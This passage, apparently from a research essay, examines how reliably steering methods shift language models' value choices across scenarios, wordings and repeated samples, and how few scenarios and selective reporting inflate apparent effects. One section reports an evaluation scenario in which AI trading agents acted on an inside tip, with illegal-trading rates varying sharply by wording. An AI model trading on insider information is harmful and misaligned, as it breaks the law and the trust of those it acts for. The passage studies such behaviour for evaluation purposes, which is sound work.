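These are the largest gaps, so they exaggerate the typical effect of wording. Libert and colleagues also calculated a stability score, which subtracts the variation expected from repeated sampling. For Llama 3.3, in a scenario about a financial company's data policy, the score implies that the rate had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points between paraphrases. That is a variance of 0.050, compared with about 0.17 from repeated sampling, so wording accounted for just under a quarter of the variance in a single response. If researchers average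 100 responses to one paraphrase, the variance from repeated sampling falls to 0.0017, but the variance from wording stays at 0.050, or about 97% of the total.

In a separate experiment, Libert and colleagues used an older scenario in which an AI agent that trades shares receives an inside tip. They varied the wording, the formatting and the names of companies, people and tools, and collected 300 responses per version. The rate of illegal trading differed between versions by 71 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 89 points for Llama 3.3. Rewording alone produced a gap of 49.5 points for DeepSeek. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in 27,000 trials. They may have firm principles about insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this published scenario. Either way, the result doesn't show how much wording affects these models in closer dilemmas.

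The results from VALACT-15K and from the single scenarios are compatible. Suppose a change of wording typically moves the rate in each scenario by 22 points, but the direction varies independently between scenarios. The average over 3,000 scenarios would then typically move by only 22/√3,000, or 0.4 points. In the variance model, the wording component Vw can therefore be tiny while the scenario-by-wording component Vsw is large. Huang and colleagues' results are good evidence that Vw is small for their instructions, but they hardly constrain Vsw.

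*Knowledge without Wisdom* found a similar pattern when language models rated transcripts of school lessons. The analysis broke down the squared difference between the ratings and a measure of how much the pupils had learned. The median estimates attributed 2% of the variance to the prompt alone and 14% to the three-way interaction of prompt, model and transcript. The estimate for the prompt was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%.

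Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions and left the Reddit posts alone, whereas Libert and colleagues rewrote the scenarios. The difference matters for steering because a paraphrased scenario affects both the steered and the unsteered response, and any shift they share cancels out in the steering effect. The steering instruction appears only in the steered condition, so the effect of its wording does not cancel. The 1.7% figure for answering as someone who holds a value is therefore the most relevant of these results to the wording of a steering prompt. A standard deviation of 1.5 points would make Vw about 0.0002, much smaller than the 0.0025 in the invented study.

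### Repeated sampling

Repeated samples vary a good deal, but averaging out this variation takes little effort. In the insider-trading experiment, the rate of illegal trading differed by 3 to 10 points between six runs of 300 responses each. If those figures are the gaps between the highest and lowest runs, they are about as large as chance would produce. For a rate near 50%, chance would make six runs differ by about 7 points.

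*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports repeated ratings of statements on a scale from −10 to 10. Pooled across models, ratings of the same statement had a standard deviation of 2.49 in one set of statements and 2.38 in another. Moral ratings could be much steadier. For Qwen2.5 72B, their standard deviation in the first set was 0.87, against 4.36 for ratings of grammaticality. Some of the variation came not from random sampling but from the other statements in the same batch of ten, which changed between queries. Averaging reduced the standard error for a statement to about 0.65, which implies around 15 ratings per statement. For morality, the median reliability of these averages rounded to 1.00. Reliability this high partly reflects how much the statements differ from one another, since a few points of noise matter little if one statement scores −9 and another 8.

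Lowering the temperature, even to zero, doesn't reliably remove the variation between repeated samples. In the insider-trading experiment, the gaps between runs were no smaller at low temperatures. Temperature can also change the result. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of responses at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6. On VALACT-15K, however, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often four models chose each value at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. As with wording, a large change in one scenario may not show up in an average over thousands.

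Repeated samples can agree even when wording affects scores, as Kishore's example showed, and testing a few extra wordings gives only a rough estimate of that effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a judge that always gives the same score under the same instructions. Across 200 simulated studies with three phrasings each, the dependability coefficient ran from 0.667 at the 5th percentile to 0.988 at the 95th. Real studies with four or five wordings estimate the wording component only slightly more precisely.

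### How much moral scenarios differ

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, estimated how much moral choices depend on the scenario and on the person choosing. They surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas in which one of the two actions broke a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Each dilemma had a basic version and three variations. One variation spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third made the victims family or friends. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma.

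Their regression used the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the rule-breaking action. The standard deviation was 1.25 across scenarios and 0.55 across participants, so the variance across scenarios was about five times as large. An average participant had a 61% chance of breaking the rule in the basic version of an average scenario. The chance was 31% in a scenario one standard deviation below average and 84% in a scenario one standard deviation above. For participants one standard deviation below and above average, facing an average scenario, the chances were 47% and 73%.

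The study tested people rather than models, and its 20 dilemmas covered only four moral rules. It also couldn't measure variation from repeated sampling, because nobody answered the same version twice. But it shows that moral dilemmas can differ greatly even when researchers select them for being ambiguous.

### From scores to steering effects

All of these analyses break down scores or errors in scores, not steering effects. Large differences between scenarios' scores don't imply a large scenario-by-steering interaction. If U is a scenario's average unsteered score and S its average steered score, the variance of the steering effect across scenarios is

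Vs = Var(U) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(U, S)

Suppose both variances are 0.09. If the steered and unsteered scores are perfectly correlated across scenarios, Vs is zero, since steering shifts every scenario by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.95, Vs is 0.009. With a correlation of 0.78, it is 0.04, as in the invented study. Scores differ between scenarios by the same amount in all three cases. Vs can also be large when unsteered scores don't vary at all. For example, a model that scores 0.5 in every scenario without steering could move strongly toward the target in some scenarios and away from it in others.

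The human survey gives an example in which added context takes the place of steering. Spelling out the good consequences raised the rate of rule-breaking by 8.3 points on average. The effect size that Sauter and Schirmer report implies that this shift had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the 20 scenarios. Only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. There is little sign, then, that the effect really differed between scenarios, although their baselines differed enormously. For the emotional and relational variations, the standard deviations were about 15 and 16 points, which leaves room for some real differences.

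The share due to judges may not carry over to steering effects either. If the same judge scores both conditions, subtracting one score from the other cancels out the judge's tendency to give high scores or to score one scenario's responses higher than another's. Only differences in how judges react to the steering itself remain, and the 43.8% and 16.7% on AILuminate don't show how large those would be.

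None of these studies estimates the variance components of a steering effect. Sauter and Schirmer came closest, in a separate experiment that used activation steering to make Llama 3.1 8B more or less responsive to the added context. They tested 11 steering strengths, from −5 to 5, on 32 scenarios that they hadn't used to build the steering vectors. For each type of context, they fitted a mixed model in which each scenario had its own baseline but all scenarios shared one slope. Each unit of steering strength increased the shift toward rule-breaking by 2.2 points for consequences, 2.6 for emotion and 1.7 for relationships.

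Those slopes are average steering effects per unit of strength. The model has the same slope for every scenario, so any scenario-by-steering interaction is left in the residual, mixed with other variation. Each scenario appears at all 11 strengths, so fitting slopes that vary by scenario to the same data could give an estimate of the interaction.

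## Does steering that works in one scenario work in others?

Researchers can measure how much steering's effect varies between scenarios only if they have a separate result for each scenario, but most studies publish only averages. The most detailed evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about models' traits and behaviour. Studies of value conflicts add some weaker evidence.

### Steering vectors that push some answers the wrong way

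*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first paper to analyse how a steering vector's effect varies from one input to the next. It used 40 datasets, most with 1,000 questions about a single trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. The paper tested two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

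For each dataset, the researchers extracted a steering vector from some of the questions and tested it on others at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how strongly the model preferred the answer with the trait at each strength, then fitted a line to the seven results. A positive slope means steering pushed the model in the intended direction.

In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. Where the typical slope was small, the questions often fell into two separate clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. The average slope over such a dataset can be positive even though the vector is close to useless for predicting how steering will affect the next question.

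Chance variation between responses can't explain this, because Tan and colleagues read the preference directly from the model's internal scores for the two answers instead of sampling responses. However, a negative slope doesn't always mean the model's answer changes, because steering can weaken a strong preference without reversing it.

Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. In some datasets, steering worked better when the answer with the trait was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". These differences remained even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data from which they extracted the vectors. The labels explained much of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. In generalizability theory, the order of the answers is a separate facet, and a study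 that shows each question in only one order can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the question.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions were usually easy to steer with them (rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). These correlations compare averages over whole datasets, so steering could still be very unreliable on single questions.

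Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama 2 7B and 36 of these datasets to look for ways to predict which traits would be hard to steer. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated examples with the trait from those without it. Braun's explanation is that some traits don't correspond well to any single direction in the model's activations, so no fixed vector can work for all inputs.

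Both checks use only the training examples, so researchers could use them to identify unreliable traits before running any test scenarios. But the checks don't predict which scenarios will go wrong. Rewriting the training prompts probably won't help much. Braun compared seven types of prompt, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same datasets.

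*Steering Geometry* gives another reason not to rely on average success. Optimising vectors to produce the desired output worked about as well for steering values as averaging differences in activations, but only the averaging methods produced vectors whose arrangement resembled Schwartz's circle of values, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. The paper suggests that the optimised vectors rely on shortcuts. If so, they may fail in scenarios where those shortcuts aren't available, although the experiments compared effects on different values and did not test new kinds of scenario.

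### Steering one value against another

Liu, Ghate and colleagues built ConflictScope, which takes a user-supplied list of values and uses a language model to write test scenarios for each pair. Filters then remove scenarios that are unrealistic or don't contain a real conflict. In one example, a woman in a nursing home has terminal cancer but believes she has a treatable condition, and her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her. Honesty favours full disclosure, while harmlessness favours talking about comfort and avoiding the prognosis.

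The tested model either picks one of two actions or talks to another model that plays the user. Its choices across all scenarios produce a ranking of the values. When Liu, Ghate and colleagues put a detailed ordering of values in the system prompt, the match with the target ranking improved by 14%, which they call moderate success.

The abstract gives no confidence interval for the 14% and no explanation of the scale. The same paper introduced the steerability score that Liu, Bhatia and colleagues later modified, so the figure may mean that steering closed 14% of the remaining gap. In that case, a model that already agreed with the target in 60% of scenarios would reach only 65.6%. The ranking also combines choices from many scenarios, so the same improvement could come from a small effect in all of them, or from a large effect in some and a reversed effect in others.

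ConflictScope targets scenarios on which models strongly disagree. This is sensible for a test of priorities, but it means the results are evidence only about contested dilemmas. Steering could well have less effect on questions that nearly every model answers the same way.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in both directions on 345 human-written, high-stakes dilemmas about medicine, business, journalism and government. It described a character who cares about both values in a dilemma but puts one first, and asked the model whether this character would find a certain action acceptable. A second description reversed the priorities. This tests whether a model can apply someone else's priorities, which is easier to score than the model's own advice but not quite the same.

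The same kind of description worked in some dilemmas and failed in others, especially for small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave the intended answer in 68% of dilemmas when the character's main value favoured the action, but only 40% when it opposed the action. GPT-5's rates were 97% and 93%. The failures include answers of "ambiguous", so not all of them are the opposite of the intended answer.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model's existing preferences limit steering. They grouped the dilemmas by pairs of broader values, such as safety against self-esteem, and measured the model's preference without a character description. They then measured how far each description shifted that preference, as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. Across pairs and models, the base preference correlated at −0.243 with the difference in steerability between the two directions (p < 0.005).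 Lee and colleagues concluded that a strong preference for one value makes it harder to steer a model toward the opposing one.

That result covers only the pairs that occurred in more than 16 dilemmas, about a quarter of all pairs. When Lee and colleagues included nearly all the others, the correlation was 0.046 (p = 0.36). Noise in the pairs with few dilemmas could easily hide a real relationship, because the standard error of the base preference can be as high as 0.125 with 16 yes-or-no dilemmas and 0.25 with four. The base preference is also part of the formula for steerability in both directions, so errors in measuring it can create a correlation or hide one.

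Even among the common pairs, the relationship was not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, though it was strong for the Qwen and Llama models (−0.63 and −0.55). The differences between small and large models were more consistent. With either set of pairs, smaller models were more likely to be much easier to steer in one direction than in the other, and larger models were easier to steer overall.

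### Ten scenarios followed over ten turns

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested steering in whole conversations. They wrote five scenarios that set self-direction against security: leaving a stable job, travelling without a fixed itinerary, moving to a less certain home, spending savings on a personal project, and giving up familiar routines. Another five set universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, against power. In one of these, a manager can spend a limited budget on their own department or on the whole organisation.

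A second language model played the user. In four of the seven conditions, the researchers steered the assistant toward one value while the user pushed toward the same value or the opposing one. They tried four steering methods: a system prompt, a system prompt with reminders when the model strayed, ordinary activation steering, and activation steering that adjusts its strength. In the other three conditions, they did not steer the assistant. This gave 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 combinations, or 570 configurations across ten scenarios and three models. Five seeds and ten turns per conversation brought the total to 28,500 replies, but each trade-off had only five scenarios.

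Liscio and colleagues measured values with a linear probe, a formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. They scored the first trade-off as the standardised estimate for self-direction minus the one for security. Without steering, the models generally leaned toward self-direction and universalism, though for two of the models the lean toward universalism was small compared with its variation across scenarios.

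When the assistant and the user pulled in opposite directions, the average score stayed on the side of the model's usual preference in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues conclude that a model's existing bias decides which side prevails. But the count records only which side the average score fell on, not how far steering moved it. If steering toward security lowered a model's score from 1.0 to 0.3, the case would still count as a win for self-direction, even though steering had removed most of the preference. The 48 cases also come from only ten scenarios and three models, so they are far from independent.

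A more direct test compares conversations where only the user pushes toward a value with conversations where the assistant is also steered toward it. Steering the assistant added little for Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with prompts had a clearer effect on Llama 3.1 70B.

#### How the effect fades

A single turn can be misleading. When a system prompt favoured self-direction and the user pushed toward security, Qwen's score was 2.10 on the first turn but stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. The average over ten turns was still positive, so the steering would have looked successful if judged by that average.

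But Qwen's score also fell without steering. To find out how much of the steering effect disappeared, we can subtract the drift in unsteered conversations where the user pushed toward security. The table shows the results for system prompts in both directions. Negative drift is movement toward security.

| Model | Drift without steering | Drift when steered toward self-direction | Effect lost | Drift when steered toward security | Effect lost |
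|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | −1.18 | −1.96 | 0.78 | −0.09 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.20 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | −0.73 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The steering effect weakened between the first and last turns in five of the six cases, and steering toward security lost more than steering toward self-direction in every model. Compared with the unsteered conversations, Qwen's steering effect shrank about as much as the other models', although its raw scores barely moved when the prompt favoured security. Liscio and colleagues describe Qwen as an exception to the general pattern of reversion. The comparison with unsteered conversations should be read with caution because the user's messages respond to the assistant's, so after the first turn the steered and unsteered models no longer receive identical inputs.

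#### Which direction breaks down

Activation steering faded less, but it sometimes made the replies incoherent. A language model rated coherence from 0 to 100. When both sides pushed toward security, ordinary activation steering reduced the rating to 25 for Qwen and 29 for Llama 8B, because the models got stuck in repetitive loops. When both pushed toward self-direction, the ratings were 88 and 91. A value score for looping text means little, so if a study reported only value scores, readers could mistake a breakdown for successful steering.

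The other trade-off contradicts the pattern in this one, which suggested that activation steering breaks down when it works against a model's bias. In the other trade-off, Llama 8B scored 25 when steered toward universalism, which it already favoured, and 85 when steered toward power. Qwen did worse when steered toward power, scoring 61 compared with 86 toward universalism.

#### What the ten scenarios can support

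A few clear cases are enough to show that a problem can occur. The study shows that steering can fade within ten turns, that a method can work in one direction and fail in the other, and that testing only the first reply can miss both problems. Testing more scenarios might show that these failures are rare.

Claims about frequency or average size are much weaker. With five scenarios, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.24 standard deviations to either side. If the standard deviation of steering effects across scenarios were 0.2, as in the invented study, the interval would be the average plus or minus 0.25. An average effect of 0.10 would be indistinguishable from zero, as would most differences between steering methods.

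Liscio and colleagues plotted the spread across scenarios, and the bands for different conditions overlap for much of the conversation. They therefore draw conclusions from the shape of the curves instead of comparing conditions turn by turn. The bands include differences between the scenarios' baselines, so they can overlap even if steering had a consistent effect. Plotting the steering effect for each scenario would show how consistent it was.

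Two trade-offs are also too few to establish that a stronger bias makes a model harder to steer. Liscio and colleagues say they can't tell how their results extend to Schwartz's other values, or to models with stronger or weaker preferences. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives 12 core pairs of conflicting values from Schwartz's theory, which gives an idea of how much remains untested. Liscio and colleagues also note that they used one simulated user, wrote every scenario in English and didn't check the probe against human judgments. They chose the strength of activation steering using results from the same ten scenarios, so it may suit these scenarios better than others.

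### Thousands of scenarios, but only a few per conflict

The study by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues looks like the opposite case, with 11,188 scenarios covering 66 values. These values come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and are more specific than Schwartz's. They include giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns.

There are 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 possible pairs of values. The researchers removed pairs with very similar descriptions, which left 2,029, and had ConflictScope generate 20 scenarios for each. Only about 28% of the 40,580 scenarios survived the quality checks:

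- 11,188 / 2,029 = 5.5 scenarios per pair, on average
- 11,188 × 2 / 66 = 339 scenarios per value, since each scenario involves two values

For any particular conflict, then, this large study has about as many scenarios as Liscio and colleagues' small one. It is much better suited to a broader claim, such as that training a model to give honest creative feedback makes it do so more often when this conflicts with other values, because the 339 scenarios set each value against about 61 others.

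If effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 between scenarios and the scenarios were independent, a claim about honest feedback in general, averaged over 339 scenarios, would have a standard error of 0.011. A claim about honest feedback against one particular value, averaged over 5.5 scenarios, would have a standard error of 0.085, almost eight times as large.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested eight combinations of base model and training method. Each combination's average score over the trained values was between 0.26 and 0.42, so fine-tuning closed roughly a quarter to two fifths of the gap to perfect alignment with the target value. This is good evidence that training on a value usually strengthens it across many kinds of conflict. However, each score combines all the scenarios for a value, so we can't tell from it in how many scenarios the model moved away from that value.

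Generating scenarios on this scale also produces errors that someone writing ten by hand would notice. Some user messages were supposed to include a document, such as a student's essay, but contained a refusal instead because the model generating them had refused to write it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found 1,240 corrupted messages, repaired 952 and dropped the rest.

### An average effect and a dependable one

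In the invented study, steering raises the score by 0.10 on average, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.20 across scenarios. If the effects are normally distributed, steering lowers the score in about 31% of scenarios, because zero is half a standard deviation below the mean.

Testing more scenarios would give a more precise estimate of the average effect and of how much the effect varies, but it wouldn't reduce the share of scenarios in which steering backfires, because that variation depends on the steering method and the scenarios themselves. With 10,000 scenarios, the researchers could be almost certain that the average effect was positive, and steering would still backfire in nearly a third of them.

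The 31% also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. All four of these invented distributions have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20:

| Steering effects across scenarios | Share that move the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 31% |
| +0.30 in half, −0.10 in half | 50% |
| +0.20 in 80%, −0.30 in 20% | 20% |
| +0.50 in 20%, no effect in 80% | 0% |

In the last case, steering never backfires but usually does nothing. In the second, it works well half the time and mildly backfires the other half, much like the datasets in which Tan and colleagues found two clusters. A mean and a standard deviation can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to look at the effects in individual scenarios.

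Whether the reversals matter depends on the claim. A company that wants its product to favour autonomy slightly more often over millions of conversations may only need the average effect. Someone who sets a preference for autonomy and then asks about one difficult decision needs steering to work in that scenario. If the effects are normally distributed, keeping reversals to 5% would require raising the average from 0.10 to 0.33 with the same spread, or reducing the standard deviation to about 0.06 with the same average.

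Simply counting the scenarios with negative results usually overstates the problem, because chance makes some weak positive effects look negative. Suppose the invented study had used one wording and five repeated samples per scenario. The variance of the measured effects across scenarios would be

Vs + Vsw + Ve/5 = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09

The standard deviation would then be 0.30 instead of 0.20, and around 37% of scenarios would appear to move the wrong way. With all four wordings and 25 samples of each, about 32% would, which is close to the true 31%. Extra samples therefore help identify the scenarios where steering backfires.

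## How can a small set of scenarios make steering look stronger than it is?

If researchers count each extra sample from the same scenarios as separate evidence about scenarios in general, the confidence interval comes out far too narrow, and an effect that depends on ten particular dilemmas looks like a general one. Researchers can also inflate the average effect by choosing which results, settings or scenarios to keep. Both problems are worse when there are few scenarios.

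### Nouns and verbs

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964. One researcher believes that people do a task, such as spelling, better with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. There is actually no difference. Each researcher draws a random set of nouns and verbs and gives the same words to every participant. The first happens to draw easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so both get statistically significant results that contradict each other.

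Both researchers did the arithmetic correctly, but each result holds only for the words on one list and doesn't carry over to nouns and verbs in general. Recruiting more participants would make both researchers more confident without fixing this, because every new participant gets the same easy words.

Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Researchers analyse the words as a fixed facet but draw conclusions as if they were a random one. Limiting the conclusions to the words tested is rarely attractive. Coleman complained that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if they apply only to their own materials, and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) quotes the remark with approval.

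Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. The warnings had little effect outside the study of language. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that psychologists who show participants photographs of people seldom account for the photographs being only a sample. They recommended a mixed model that treats both participants and stimuli as random.

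Westfall and his co-authors applied this remedy to brain scans. In one dataset, 111 people looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. The usual analysis treats the people as a random sample but not the pictures. For the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, this analysis put the difference between faces and shapes at 26 standard errors and the difference between angry and fearful faces at 3.3. When they treated the pictures as a random sample too, the differences fell to 2.8 and 0.7 standard errors. The amygdala probably responds more to faces than to shapes, but the data no longer gave any reason to think that it distinguishes anger from fear.

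### Counting mangoes

Ball and colleagues showed that tests of language models invite the same mistake. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, with a new random list in each of 500 trials. Then they changed one feature at a time. These are the results for lists of 20 items:

| Version of the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question first, then a list with about half mangoes | 48.2% |
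| List first, then the question | 76.2% |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach" | 29.6% |
| About 70% mangoes | 30.8% |

With 500 trials, the usual margin of error for the first version is 4.4 percentage points either way. The other three results fall far outside it. The margin is correct for that question about mangoes and peaches, but Ball and colleagues point out that it is only a lower bound for counting in general.

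It was also hard to guess which changes would help. Attaching a person's name to each of 15 numbers raised GPT-4's success at finding the median from 53% to 90%, but lowered its success at sorting the list from 95% to 36%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these tasks may be unusually hard for models of its kind, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the gaps. The experiment also has too few versions of each feature to estimate a variance component. But it does show that people can't reliably guess which features are safe to leave fixed.

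A large number of test items is no protection if they come from a few sources. GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, has 5,000 questions, all made by changing the names and numbers in 100 originals. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions and suggested that their reasoning was limited. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, treating the 100 originals as a random sample, and found a significant change in only eight. The other twelve may still have got slightly worse without the change reaching significance, but the evidence was much weaker than one would expect from 5,000 questions.

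The sample of models can also be unrepresentative. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models, where earlier studies had tried them on a handful. Many of the models showed no improvement.

### A thousand responses from ten scenarios

In the invented study, a single steering effect has a variance of 0.2525. If the researchers treat all 1,000 effects as independent, they get a standard error of

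√(0.2525 / 1,000) = 0.016

and a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.13. Steering seems to work beyond any reasonable doubt. The table compares this naive result with the correct ones for three different claims.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, 1,000 independent effects | 0.016 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| These ten scenarios and these four wordings | 0.014 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
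| These ten scenarios, other wordings | 0.033 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Other scenarios of this kind, other wordings | 0.071 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

The naive interval is about right for predicting what would happen if the researchers ran exactly the same prompts again, but it is less than a quarter as wide as it should be for a claim about new scenarios.

Suppose the true average effect is zero. The researchers would call any average beyond ±0.031 (1.96 times the naive standard error) significant. But their averages would actually vary with a standard deviation of 0.071, so about 66% of such studies would find a significant effect, instead of the intended 5%. Half of those, or 33% of all studies, would find an effect in the desired direction. Westfall and colleagues found similar false-positive rates, up to 65%, in simulated brain-imaging experiments.

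Collecting more responses makes the problem worse. With 250 samples per combination instead of 25, the true standard error would barely change, from 0.071 to 0.070, but the naive standard error would fall to 0.005. About 89% of studies would then find an effect that doesn't exist.

Survey statisticians have a convenient way to express the problem, the design effect. If each scenario contributes *m* steering effects, and two effects from the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, then clustering multiplies the variance of the average by

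1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is 100, and the correlation due to scenarios is the scenarios' share of the variance, 0.04 / 0.2525 = 0.158. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.158 = 16.7, so the 1,000 pairs of responses give about as much information as 60 independent pairs (1,000 / 16.7). Because the scenarios also share the same four wordings, the true figure is closer to 50.

With a correlation of 0.158, responses from ten scenarios can never be worth more than 10 / 0.158 = 63 independent pairs, however many the researchers collect. Ten pairs per scenario would already be worth 41. The correlation would matter little with only two or three responses per scenario.

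### An imprecise average is not a biased one

None of this biases the average upward. If many teams each drew ten scenarios at random, their averages would vary widely, but they would be too low as often as too high. Likewise, in the brain scans, treating the pictures as a random sample barely changed the estimated responses but made them less certain.

The bias comes from selection. Suppose the true average effect is 0.05, every team calculates its standard error correctly, and journals publish only significant results. With a standard error of 0.071, a team's average has to reach 0.14, or 2.8 times the true effect, to be significant. About one team in ten would reach that by chance, and the average of their published results would be 0.17, more than three times the true effect.

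Correct standard errors don't prevent exaggeration. With the naive standard error, about 60% of teams would report a significant positive effect, averaging 0.095, and 13% would report a significant negative one. The correct standard error removes most of these unjustified claims, but the few results that are still significant are even more inflated. Publishing every result would remove this bias, and using more scenarios would reduce it, because an average closer to the true effect could then be significant.

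### Choosing the steering strength on the test scenarios

Suppose researchers try five steering strengths on the same ten scenarios and report the best one, although none has any effect on average. If the errors of the five averages were independent, the best would show an effect of 0.08 on average. In practice the errors are correlated because the scenarios are the same, but even with a correlation of 0.8, the best would still show an effect of 0.04 on average.

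In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched over layers and strengths for each way of building a steering vector and kept the best score. They reasonably call this score the method's steering potential, since it measures what the method can achieve with the best settings for those questions. Users shouldn't expect the same score on new questions. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores themselves, because they searched for the best settings for every method.

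The usual precaution is to tune on one set of scenarios and test on another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), which steered models away from agreeing with users' opinions, divided 300 questions into two halves, keeping both answer orders of each question in the same half. Kelkar and colleagues chose the steering strength on one half and measured the effect on the other. Even so, 12% to 15% of the questions in each test run had also been in the tuning set of another run, and they don't know how much this affected the results.

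When there are few scenarios, setting some aside for tuning leaves even fewer for testing, which may be why Liscio and colleagues chose their steering strength on the same ten scenarios they used for the results. But tuning on the test scenarios also distorts the results most when there are few of them. All else equal, the error due to the choice of scenarios is almost four times as large with ten scenarios as with 150, so the chosen strength is more likely to look good by chance.

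### Eleven emotional cues

The clearest documented case of such selection comes from prompting. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added sentences like "This is very important to my career" to prompts. They tested 11 such sentences with six models on 45 tasks, and reported relative improvements of 8.00% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

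The paper's table gives scores for both the average cue and the best cue in each task. The cues were added to prompts written by people or generated by a program, and some prompts included worked examples.

| Tasks and prompts | No cue | Average cue | Best cue for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, generated prompts | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
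| Instruction Induction, human prompts with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction, generated prompts with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| BIG-Bench, human prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, generated prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

If we calculate the relative gain in each row from the last column and average the rows for each group of tasks, we get exactly 8.00% and 115%. So the headline figures appear to use the best cue for each task, chosen on the same tasks that supplied the scores. Using the average cue instead gives 2.2% and 61%. Most of the 61% comes from the last row, where the starting score is so low that a gain of 2.81 points is a 118% increase.

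Choosing the best of 11 cues would produce a gain even if all of them were useless. If their scores differed only by chance, the best would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Li and colleagues published both sets of scores, but anyone who read only the abstract would have got the wrong idea.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) noticed the problem in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*. They put the average cue's gain on BIG-Bench at only 4.42%, which would make sense if they left out the generated prompts. They then ran a replication with newer models and 750 hand-checked questions, picking a cue at random for each question. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not significant (p = 0.74). This doesn't prove that the cues never worked, because the questions and models differed from the originals, but it does suggest that the cues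 are unreliable.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested a different kind of emotional sentence, in which users express their own feelings. Adding a fixed emotion usually changed accuracy only slightly, while choosing an emotion to suit each question improved it more reliably. Zhao and colleagues used separate questions to train the program that chose the emotion, so the choice was legitimate.

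*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) describes this problem in prompting research. Earlier studies claimed that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but often used many additional examples to choose the prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower.

The evidence about activation steering is less direct. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for relying mainly on subjective demonstrations. Readers can't tell how many less impressive examples the researchers left out of such demonstrations. Pres and colleagues found some methods less effective than published results suggested, but they attribute this to poor evaluation methods and do not accuse anyone of picking favourable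 examples.

### Keeping the scenarios where steering works

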